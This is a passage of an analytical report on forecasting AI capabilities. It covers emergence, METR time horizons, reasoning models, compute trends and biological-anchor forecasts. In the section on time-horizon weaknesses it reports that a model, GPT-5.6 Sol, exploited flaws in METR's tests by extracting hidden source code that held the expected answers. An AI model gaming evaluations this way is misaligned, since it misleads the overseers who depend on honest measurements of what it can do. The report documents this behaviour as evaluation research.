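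This makes it risky to draw conclusions from one model. If a fifth of training runs at some size produce an ability, a developer who trains one model has an 80% chance of missing it, and one who trains ten still has about an 11% chance. The share of successful runs may rise gradually with size even when a graph with one model per size shows a jump. Forecasting that share seems more sensible, but it requires many training runs, and people usually want to know about the one large model that a developer plans to build.

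Baherwani and colleagues traced the sudden change to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier words. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own learned pattern of which words to draw on. The researchers took the first saved version of a model that could do a task and copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier version already had most of what the task required apart from the right attention patterns.

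They measured the probability of the correct next token, a gradual measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. This probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next, so strict scoring can't explain the jump. However, the jump occurred over training time, not model size, and most saved versions were 1,000 training steps apart. The models were also tiny by current standards. Chance may matter mainly for abilities that a model of a given size can only just learn.

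Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve "emergence" for cases where a network forms a new, simpler internal representation that helps it do the task. They don't require the change to be sudden or accept a jump in scores as sufficient evidence. Their definition doesn't help determine when an ability appears, but it suggests looking inside the network for early signs of one.

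### Timing an ability from its precursor

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to forecast the emergence of induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has appeared before. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", the model should predict "B". Induction usually takes two attention heads. One looks at the previous token and records at the position of "B" that "A" came before it. The other uses that record to find "B" and copy it. The previous-token head tends to form first, so Howe used it as a warning that induction would follow.

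Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language, changing only the seed. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Models whose previous-token heads formed earlier also developed induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training needed to reach induction. A rule based on the ordinary loss had the same correlation but a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was detecting induction as it appeared.

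The correlation overstates the achievement, because the times varied little between runs. A guess of 6,525 steps for every run would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps, or about 13%. Howe's forecasts were still clearly better. They gave a range only 300 steps wide, which contained the true time in all 15 runs held back for testing. With the rule fixed in advance, the range also contained the true time in 10 out of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 out of 10 runs in a different artificial language.

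Howe then tried to make the rule fail. In one language, looking at the previous token was useful for reasons unrelated to induction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs that Howe had set up so that induction couldn't develop. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour as well as the previous-token head removed these false alarms. The fixed warning time also failed, because halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. Across 80 runs, the warning typically came 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared, and a proportional rule based on this worked in all five runs of a new test.

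This is good evidence that someone who knows how an ability forms can predict when it will appear, at least in small networks. Howe says this doesn't yet apply to the largest models. Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that people worry about. A leading developer also has only one run of its largest model, and no comparison runs in which the ability can't form, so it couldn't measure how often false alarms occur. In Howe's experiments with other small networks, thresholds fitted to one kind of task failed on another, and on one set of tasks no rule could keep false alarms below 5%.

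### Why small experiments mislead

Some failures of prediction may come from poor experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. Small models were very sensitive to these choices. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they couldn't find a reliable scaling law. They could see one with 64 combinations, and it was accurate with 256. Larger models were easier to tune, which helps to explain why many researchers had concluded that scaling laws don't hold for small models.

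Long extrapolations were unreliable even with careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent sets of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because small models contain little information about the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. OpenAI's successful prediction using a ten-thousandth of the compute is impressive, but an outsider with a few small models shouldn't expect to match it.

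Predicting performance on tasks is harder still. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. They also cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their designs differ. Researchers can therefore often compare two designs by loss alone, but not when the training data differ.

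For all of these methods, someone also has to identify the task first. OpenAI had to choose HumanEval, Snell and colleagues needed examples to fine-tune on, and Howe had to know both the ability and the circuit behind it. This seriously limits their use for predicting generality, because a more general model may be able to do tasks that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues cite *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game whose developers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

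## Reasoning models and agents, 2024 to 2026

From GPT-3 until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. With reasoning models, they also used computing power for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and for longer thinking on each question. They connected these models to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and let them work through long tasks as agents.

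### Learning from checkable answers

OpenAI hasn't published its full method for o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one when it released R1 in January 2025. The developer starts with a pretrained language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with numerical answers or programming tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning, and the program marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning like that in its successful attempts.

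DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts per question, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). Each attempt gets a reward r, which is essentially 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The strength of the adjustment is

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

taken over the 16 attempts. If four are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference between them to learn from. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and pretraining supplies one.

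R1-Zero's score on the mathematics exam that OpenAI had used for o1 rose from 16% to 71% during this training. Its answers also grew longer, although DeepSeek hadn't rewarded length.

A developer can also use more computation at answer time by letting a model make many attempts. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 99% chance of including a right answer, but the right answer is hard to pick out. Taking the most common answer raised the score of Minerva, a 2022 Google model, from 34% to 50% on a set of competition problems, though according to the Stanford slides the gains level off before 100 attempts. A reliable checker can find a right answer even if it appears only once.

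### The published precursors

Most of these ideas were public well before o1:

- **April 2021.** Andy Jones trained programs similar to AlphaZero to play the board game Hex. With ten times more training, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the computation during play.
- **October 2021.** Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published 8,500 school mathematics problems and trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is right. Using it to choose among 100 attempts helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger.
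- **March 2022.** Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR. A model wrote out its reasoning on many questions, the researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and they repeated the cycle.
- **May 2023.** In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train a verifier. Choosing among up to 1,860 attempts, it found a correct solution to 78% of competition problems, compared with 72% for a verifier trained only on final answers.
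- **August 2024.** Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a small model could beat one 14 times larger if it spent its extra computation well at answer time, provided it could already solve the problem sometimes.

OpenAI's interest was also public. Noam Brown, who had built superhuman poker programs, joined in July 2023 and announced a plan to find a general version of the search methods that had worked in games. He wrote that an answer could be worth 1,000 times the cost if it included a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories.

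An attentive outsider could therefore have predicted that some laboratory would train a language model to reason at length, and that mathematics and programming would benefit first because their answers are easy to check. Jones's exchange rate also allowed a rough guess at the size of the gain. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. If the rate for Hex applied to language models, using about 140 times as much compute at answer time would have produced the same gain. But nobody had shown that it did, and early results for language models gave reason to doubt it. Minerva's gains levelled off, and performance with Cobbe's verifier began to fall beyond about 400 attempts.

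Earlier papers were a poor guide to the method that worked. The strongest result before 2024 came from judging individual reasoning steps, but DeepSeek reported little success with this or with the kind of tree search AlphaGo used. Rewarding final answers worked better. The papers also didn't indicate when the jump would come. An outsider could have made nearly the same argument in mid-2022, more than two years before it happened.

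### How large was the jump to o3?

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, three months after the first version of o1. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. Language models' scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. o3 scored 76% within the contest's cost limit and 88% with 172 times as much computation.

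The earlier rate was 1.25 points a year, so by AI Impacts' measure the 71-point gap equals about 57 years of progress. This greatly exaggerates the jump. A straight line is a poor fit for a score that starts near zero, and OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles. In June 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had got GPT-4o above 40% by having it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keeping those that worked on the examples. A forecaster who knew this could have expected a much higher score from a model trained to search for its own answers.

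Epoch AI reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with automatically checkable answers, rose from 2% to about 24%. The benchmark was only six weeks old, so there was no earlier trend to compare this with. OpenAI had also funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems. When Epoch AI later tested the public version of o3, it scored about 10%, which was still five times the old record. The lower score was probably due in part to the public version using less computation.

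### Locating the change of slope

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, provides a longer series. Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and looked for a date when the slope changed:

1. Choose a candidate date and fit two straight lines that meet there.
2. Add up the squared distances between the lines and the scores.
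3. Repeat for 5,000 dates and keep the one with the smallest total.

The best-fitting date for the change in slope was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. Two lines will nearly always fit better than one, so Epoch AI also used measures that penalise the extra flexibility. In 2,000 random resamplings of the data, two lines still scored better than one 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% of the time on a stricter one. The faster slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the slower one, with 90% confidence.

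The date is less certain, and its 90% interval, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends before o1 came out on 12 September. One likely reason is that the two fitted lines have to meet, so if the best score jumped when reasoning models arrived, the fit would have to start bending earlier to reach the new level.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed that constraint. It fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. There was a one-off jump between the two lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. But longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time all arrived within a few months, so the result doesn't isolate the cause.

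Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When o1 came out, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, was almost 19 points above the line for other models, or about three years ahead. Both gaps are well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump, so the larger change was in the rate of progress.

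A forecaster could have noticed the change quickly but not immediately. The first two o1 models scored about 136 and 137, when an ordinary new model had a 90% chance of scoring between about 127 and 138. The full o1 scored 143 in December 2024, clearly above the corresponding range of 129 to 139. Epoch AI calculated these ranges later, using some data that nobody had in 2024. It was harder to tell whether the faster pace would last, and Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that this was still unclear in early 2025.

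### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

The agents' progress is easier to follow on a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced one called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

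METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a logistic curve. For a task that takes people t hours, the estimated chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

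The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against interpreting the result as the length of time an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. The tasks are also self-contained, so the human times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of someone who knows the project.

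The first paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. With the larger task set, METR (2026) found about the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, but shorter ones of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
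| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the one for Mythos Preview from The Decoder.

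A forecaster who started from o3's two hours and assumed a doubling every seven months would have expected about seven hours by April 2026. Mythos Preview was at least seven months ahead of that forecast. Doubling every four months would have given about 15 hours, close to the result. Both rates were plausible in spring 2025, and the choice between them affected the forecast more than anything else.

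The faster rate was still uncertain in mid-2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by that August. GPT-5's time horizon was less than half that. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

### Weaknesses of the time horizon

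METR has nearly run out of tasks that are long enough. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

Cheating can affect a time horizon estimate even more than the choice of tasks does. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gives a time horizon of 11 hours, leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement.

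The growth rate in time horizons seems more robust than the estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3.

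Doubling the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. The best models crossed that range between 2023 and 2024, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from using human time to measure difficulty. This can't explain all of the speed-up, because time horizons were still doubling about every four months between o3 and Mythos Preview, when they were already well beyond 30 minutes.

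In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the set, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

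### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested whether the model's hacking ability was the sudden jump it appeared to be, by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a special version of its index. The released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a straight line fitted to results since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

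Seven months is a small gap by AI Impacts' standard, and the trend was little more than a year old. Someone extending the line could have expected a model with these skills before the end of 2026. The practical effect was still large. An attack usually needs many steps to work in sequence, so small gains at each step multiply. If an attack has ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 80% to 95% increases the chance of completing it from 11% to 60%. In one simulated attack on an industrial network, Mythos Preview succeeded in three attempts out of ten, and every other model had failed all ten. Wiblin makes the related point in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight lines on graphs don't rule out huge jumps in practical effect.

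The trend was also hard to see at the time. Some evaluators had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and many existing benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the two models. Harder tests released later showed the difference.

These results mostly concern exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme also included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so more spending could explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

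### Did any trend point to the mathematical proofs?

Mathematics produced the more surprising results. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven million-dollar prize problems. It showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. *Understanding AI* reported the result that month.

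The level of mathematics that AI could do had clearly risen. Language models struggled with school problems in 2021. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. The best FrontierMath score was 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Even that last rise was only partly predictable. We can extend the scores along an S-shaped curve by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of a right answer. If the fit starts from the 2% of November 2024 and ends with the 41% of December 2025, the curve reaches roughly 85% by September 2026. If it starts from o3's 24% instead, the curve reaches only about 55%. Only the first forecast is good, and there was no obvious reason to prefer it.

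Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have shown when AI would solve the famous open problems. FrontierMath's questions have known answers, while nobody knew whether existing mathematics was enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Todd, who like nearly everyone else had underestimated progress in mathematics, had expected a larger gap between answering such questions and having new insights. METR's scale doesn't help either, because it rates tasks by how long they take people, and no person has solved these problems. Forecasters also couldn't mark an unsolved problem on a graph of benchmark scores the way they could mark professional players' ratings in Go.

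Major projects also have far larger budgets than benchmark tests. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent running for a hundred years. A forecaster can learn little about what such an effort can achieve from the benchmark score of a single agent with a modest budget. As with AlphaGo, the forecaster would have had to predict that a company would make the effort.

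Under large assumptions, ordinary trends could lead to famous proofs. Suppose the time horizon was the same for mathematics as for software and kept doubling every four months from Mythos Preview's 16 hours. It would have been about 58 hours in late November 2026. If β is 1, METR's formula then gives a 0.6% chance of solving a problem that would take a person 10,000 hours. Developers who tried 1,000 such problems could expect about six successes, and the public would hear mostly about those. No data supports extending the curve that far, but the calculation shows why typical performance can be a bad guide to the best results when developers can attempt many problems and check every answer.

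A forecaster could therefore have reasonably expected AI to produce important new results in mathematics, and to do so sooner than in fields without a reliable way to check results. However, no published trend pointed to 2026 or to the Riemann hypothesis.

### Breadth or level?

Much of the progress since 2024 has been in a few kinds of work. Progress sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 report, but those three depend heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML, tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, allowing five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, although the series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

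Tasks that require judgement show a similar gap. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for such work because a program can't easily mark the result.

But agents did widen the range of tasks. OSWorld tests whether they can do simple jobs on an ordinary computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 24.5% at the end of 2024 to 72.6% a year later, which is about what people scored when the benchmark came out. The goal of OpenAI's Universe in 2016 was an agent that could use a screen and keyboard. Agents could now do this with some success because they had already learned in pretraining what buttons and menus are for.

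Breadth has therefore increased under the test for a jump in generality, since one trained model can answer questions, repair software and operate a computer. It is less clear that adding a task has become easier. A user can often describe a job to an agent, but a developer who wants high reliability must still build practice problems with a checker and train the model on them. This is a little like the Atari systems of 2013, which had to be trained on each game, except that all the training now goes into one network.

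Gains in level may also turn into gains in breadth after a delay. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, including self-driving, but from very different starting points. A researcher who co-wrote the original paper, writing for METR (2026), estimates that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both keep doubling every four months, computer use will reach any given time horizon about 21 to 27 months after software. If they double every seven months, the delay will be about three to four years. These figures are rough, and METR warns in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that much of the data outside software is less robust. They also don't apply to work that nobody has found a good way to score.

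## Forecasts based on computing power

Forecasters can't extend a benchmark trend until the benchmark exists, but every training run uses computing power, so training compute is one of the few measurements that covers Atari programs, AlphaGo and language models. Two well-known attempts at forecasting used it. In 2018, OpenAI measured how fast the largest training runs were growing. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative system, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

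### OpenAI's trend line

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of 15 prominent systems. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI multiplied the operations needed for one training example by the number of examples processed. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the days of training and the fraction of that speed they probably reached, usually a third. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, both methods gave between 0.005 and 0.006 petaflop/s-days, the unit used earlier for GPT-3. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, which is accurate enough to track a 300,000-fold increase.

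The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold a year. (OpenAI first published a figure of 3.5 months, which still appears in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018).) Chips had improved, but most of the growth came from researchers spending more to use more chips at once. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told a congressional committee that he expected it to last another five.

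Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated when the growth in compute would become unaffordable. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and 1% of American GDP in five or six. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years. Carey presented these dates as upper bounds.

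The trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it, long before anyone ran out of money. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found that computing power doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. To stay on the trend, a training run in 2021 would have needed about 100 times as much computing power as GPT-3 and would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

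Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems and suggested that OpenAI had counted a one-off rise in budgets as steady growth. The compute of ordinary systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few companies began training much larger systems, and the compute of these doubled about every ten months. OpenAI had drawn a single line from AlexNet in the first group to AlphaGo Zero in the second. This explanation is plausible, though Sevilla and colleagues chose the systems in the second group partly by eye, and the ten-month figure comes from only 16 systems.

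All three rates can be tested against GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly five times that of the open model Falcon-180B.

| Assumed doubling time | Predicted growth, AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 | Predicted growth, GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 570,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
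| 6 months | 1,800-fold | 51-fold |
| 10 months | 90-fold | 11-fold |
| Actual | about 120-fold | about 60-fold |

A forecast that starts from AlphaGo Zero and uses OpenAI's rate is too high by a factor of nearly 5,000. The slower rates give much better forecasts, but each is accurate from only one of the two starting points, because the record barely changed between 2017 and 2020 and then rose quickly. Rahman and colleagues describe growth of about fourfold a year, which matches the six-month doubling rate.

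### AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3

The years in which the record barely moved were also the years in which language models became general. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Its training compute was therefore

6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.14 × 10²³ operations,

or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For AlphaGo Zero, Carey gives 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ operations.

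A rough count from DeepMind's published design gives a higher figure. In its longer training run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself and ran about 1,600 simulations before each move. Its network needs about 34 billion operations to evaluate one position. If each simulation evaluates one position and a game lasts 200 moves, the total is

(2.9 × 10⁷) × 200 × 1,600 × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) = 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

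The near-perfect match with GPT-3 is a coincidence, since the length of a game is a guess and the search can reuse some evaluations. But GPT-3 probably used at most about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5 times as much.

OpenAI's trend implied that the record for training compute would double by early 2018. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, behind that schedule, so AI Impacts' measure gives it a discontinuity of about minus 2.3 years. Anyone tracking the largest training run would have seen a slowdown rather than signs of a jump.

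Training compute doesn't measure what a system is learning. Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into playing Go, while GPT-3's went into predicting text on almost every subject. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used 268 petaflop/s-days, a seventh of AlphaGo Zero's total, yet could do a far wider range of tasks. Even among language systems, compute didn't reliably predict breadth. Google's 2016 translation system used 79 petaflop/s-days, by OpenAI's very rough estimate, and could only translate. GPT-2 used tens of petaflop/s-days and could attempt several kinds of task, though it did most of them badly.

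The most important new designs also needed very little compute. The Atari network of 2013 used about 1/200 as much as AlexNet. The original transformer, published in 2017, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's total. OpenAI listed it in an appendix of results that hadn't needed much compute.

A forecaster who followed language models separately would have done better. The computing power used in their largest training runs grew very roughly a hundredfold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws gave a good idea of the loss to expect. But the forecaster would have had to choose language models in advance.

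### Cotra's biological anchors

Carey had also compared OpenAI's trend with the human brain's computation. A middling estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days over an 18-year childhood, which the trend would have passed within 3.5 years. But the published estimates implied anything from 200 to 7 × 10¹³ petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded the lowest.

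Cotra's report was a much more thorough attempt to use such comparisons. It estimated four quantities:

1. The compute needed to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020.
2. How quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement.
3. How quickly computation would get cheaper.
4. How much a developer would spend on one training run.

For each future year, Cotra then calculated the probability that the largest affordable run would be big enough.

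Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra took a weighted average of several biological reference points, or anchors. One of the lowest is the computation a brain does before adulthood. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ operations, only about three times the total used to train GPT-3. Other anchors estimate how much training a neural network comparable to the brain would need. These estimates range from about 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ operations, depending on whether the network must learn to plan over seconds or years. The highest anchor is the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution.

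Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks why a model with mostly sound assumptions gave a date that now looks about twenty years too late.

### How one input moved the date

The last three quantities combine into effective compute:

effective compute = operations per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic efficiency.

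Algorithmic efficiency is 1 for the methods of 2020, and 2 for methods that get the same result from half the operations. Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply too. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait is

years = log(compute required / compute available now) / log g.

Alexander draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's later data with the inputs used by Cotra and by Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of the model. The forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on hardware prices and spending but did not account for developers also training for longer. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which was forecast to grow 1.3-fold a year but grew about threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between forecast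 and actual growth in effective compute.

To see the effect of algorithmic progress alone, suppose a transformative system needs 10¹² times the effective compute available in 2020, and all other factors together increase effective compute 2.8-fold a year, as the forecasts implied.

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Growth per year | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 22 years |
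| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 18 years |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 3.0-fold | 13 years |
| Machine translation, 2014–2017 | 3.9-fold | 12 years |

Cotra's own date was later than the first row suggests because the full model allowed for slower growth in later decades and for a wide range of requirements. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030.

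An error in the growth rate compounds every year, unlike an error in the requirement. At Cotra's growth rate, a requirement 100 times smaller would bring the date forward by less than four years.

Forecasting the growth of spending also meant forecasting what companies would decide to do. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of a final training run roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022. By Carey's figures, the computation that hardware provided per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.8 each year. Cotra deserves credit for foreseeing in 2020 that companies would spend on this scale.

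### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model with the least research behind it. The main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained newer image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can directly optimise a narrow benchmark, whereas no one could yet measure progress toward a transformative system. An older study of chess, Go and other fields found similar or slightly slower rates.

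But Hernandez and Brown had argued that their figure was probably too low. In translation, the transformer had matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. Measuring progress on an old task also misses the gains that made a new ability possible. They guessed that enlarging the 2013 Atari system until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more.

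A reader in 2020 therefore had reason to assume a much faster rate. Using the translation figure would have made the date in the table ten years earlier, but it would have been a bold choice because that figure came from comparing just two systems.

Later estimates are mostly higher than Cotra's. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI used results from more than 200 language models to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which means efficiency grew between 1.8-fold and 5-fold a year. Progress in Go has been similar. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the robotics researcher Eric Jang says that by 2020 the open-source program KataGo had cut the compute needed to train a very strong player 40-fold.

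Algorithmic efficiency may not be a separate factor at all. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tested many individual improvements on small models and reviewed published results for others. Together, these improvements explained a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implied about 22,000-fold. Most of the additional gain they could explain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If so, a change in design can help a large developer a great deal but a small one only a little, and no single yearly rate applies to both. The formula for effective compute would still be useful for describing past progress, but a forecaster couldn't safely project each of its factors separately.

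### Was the requirement wrong too?

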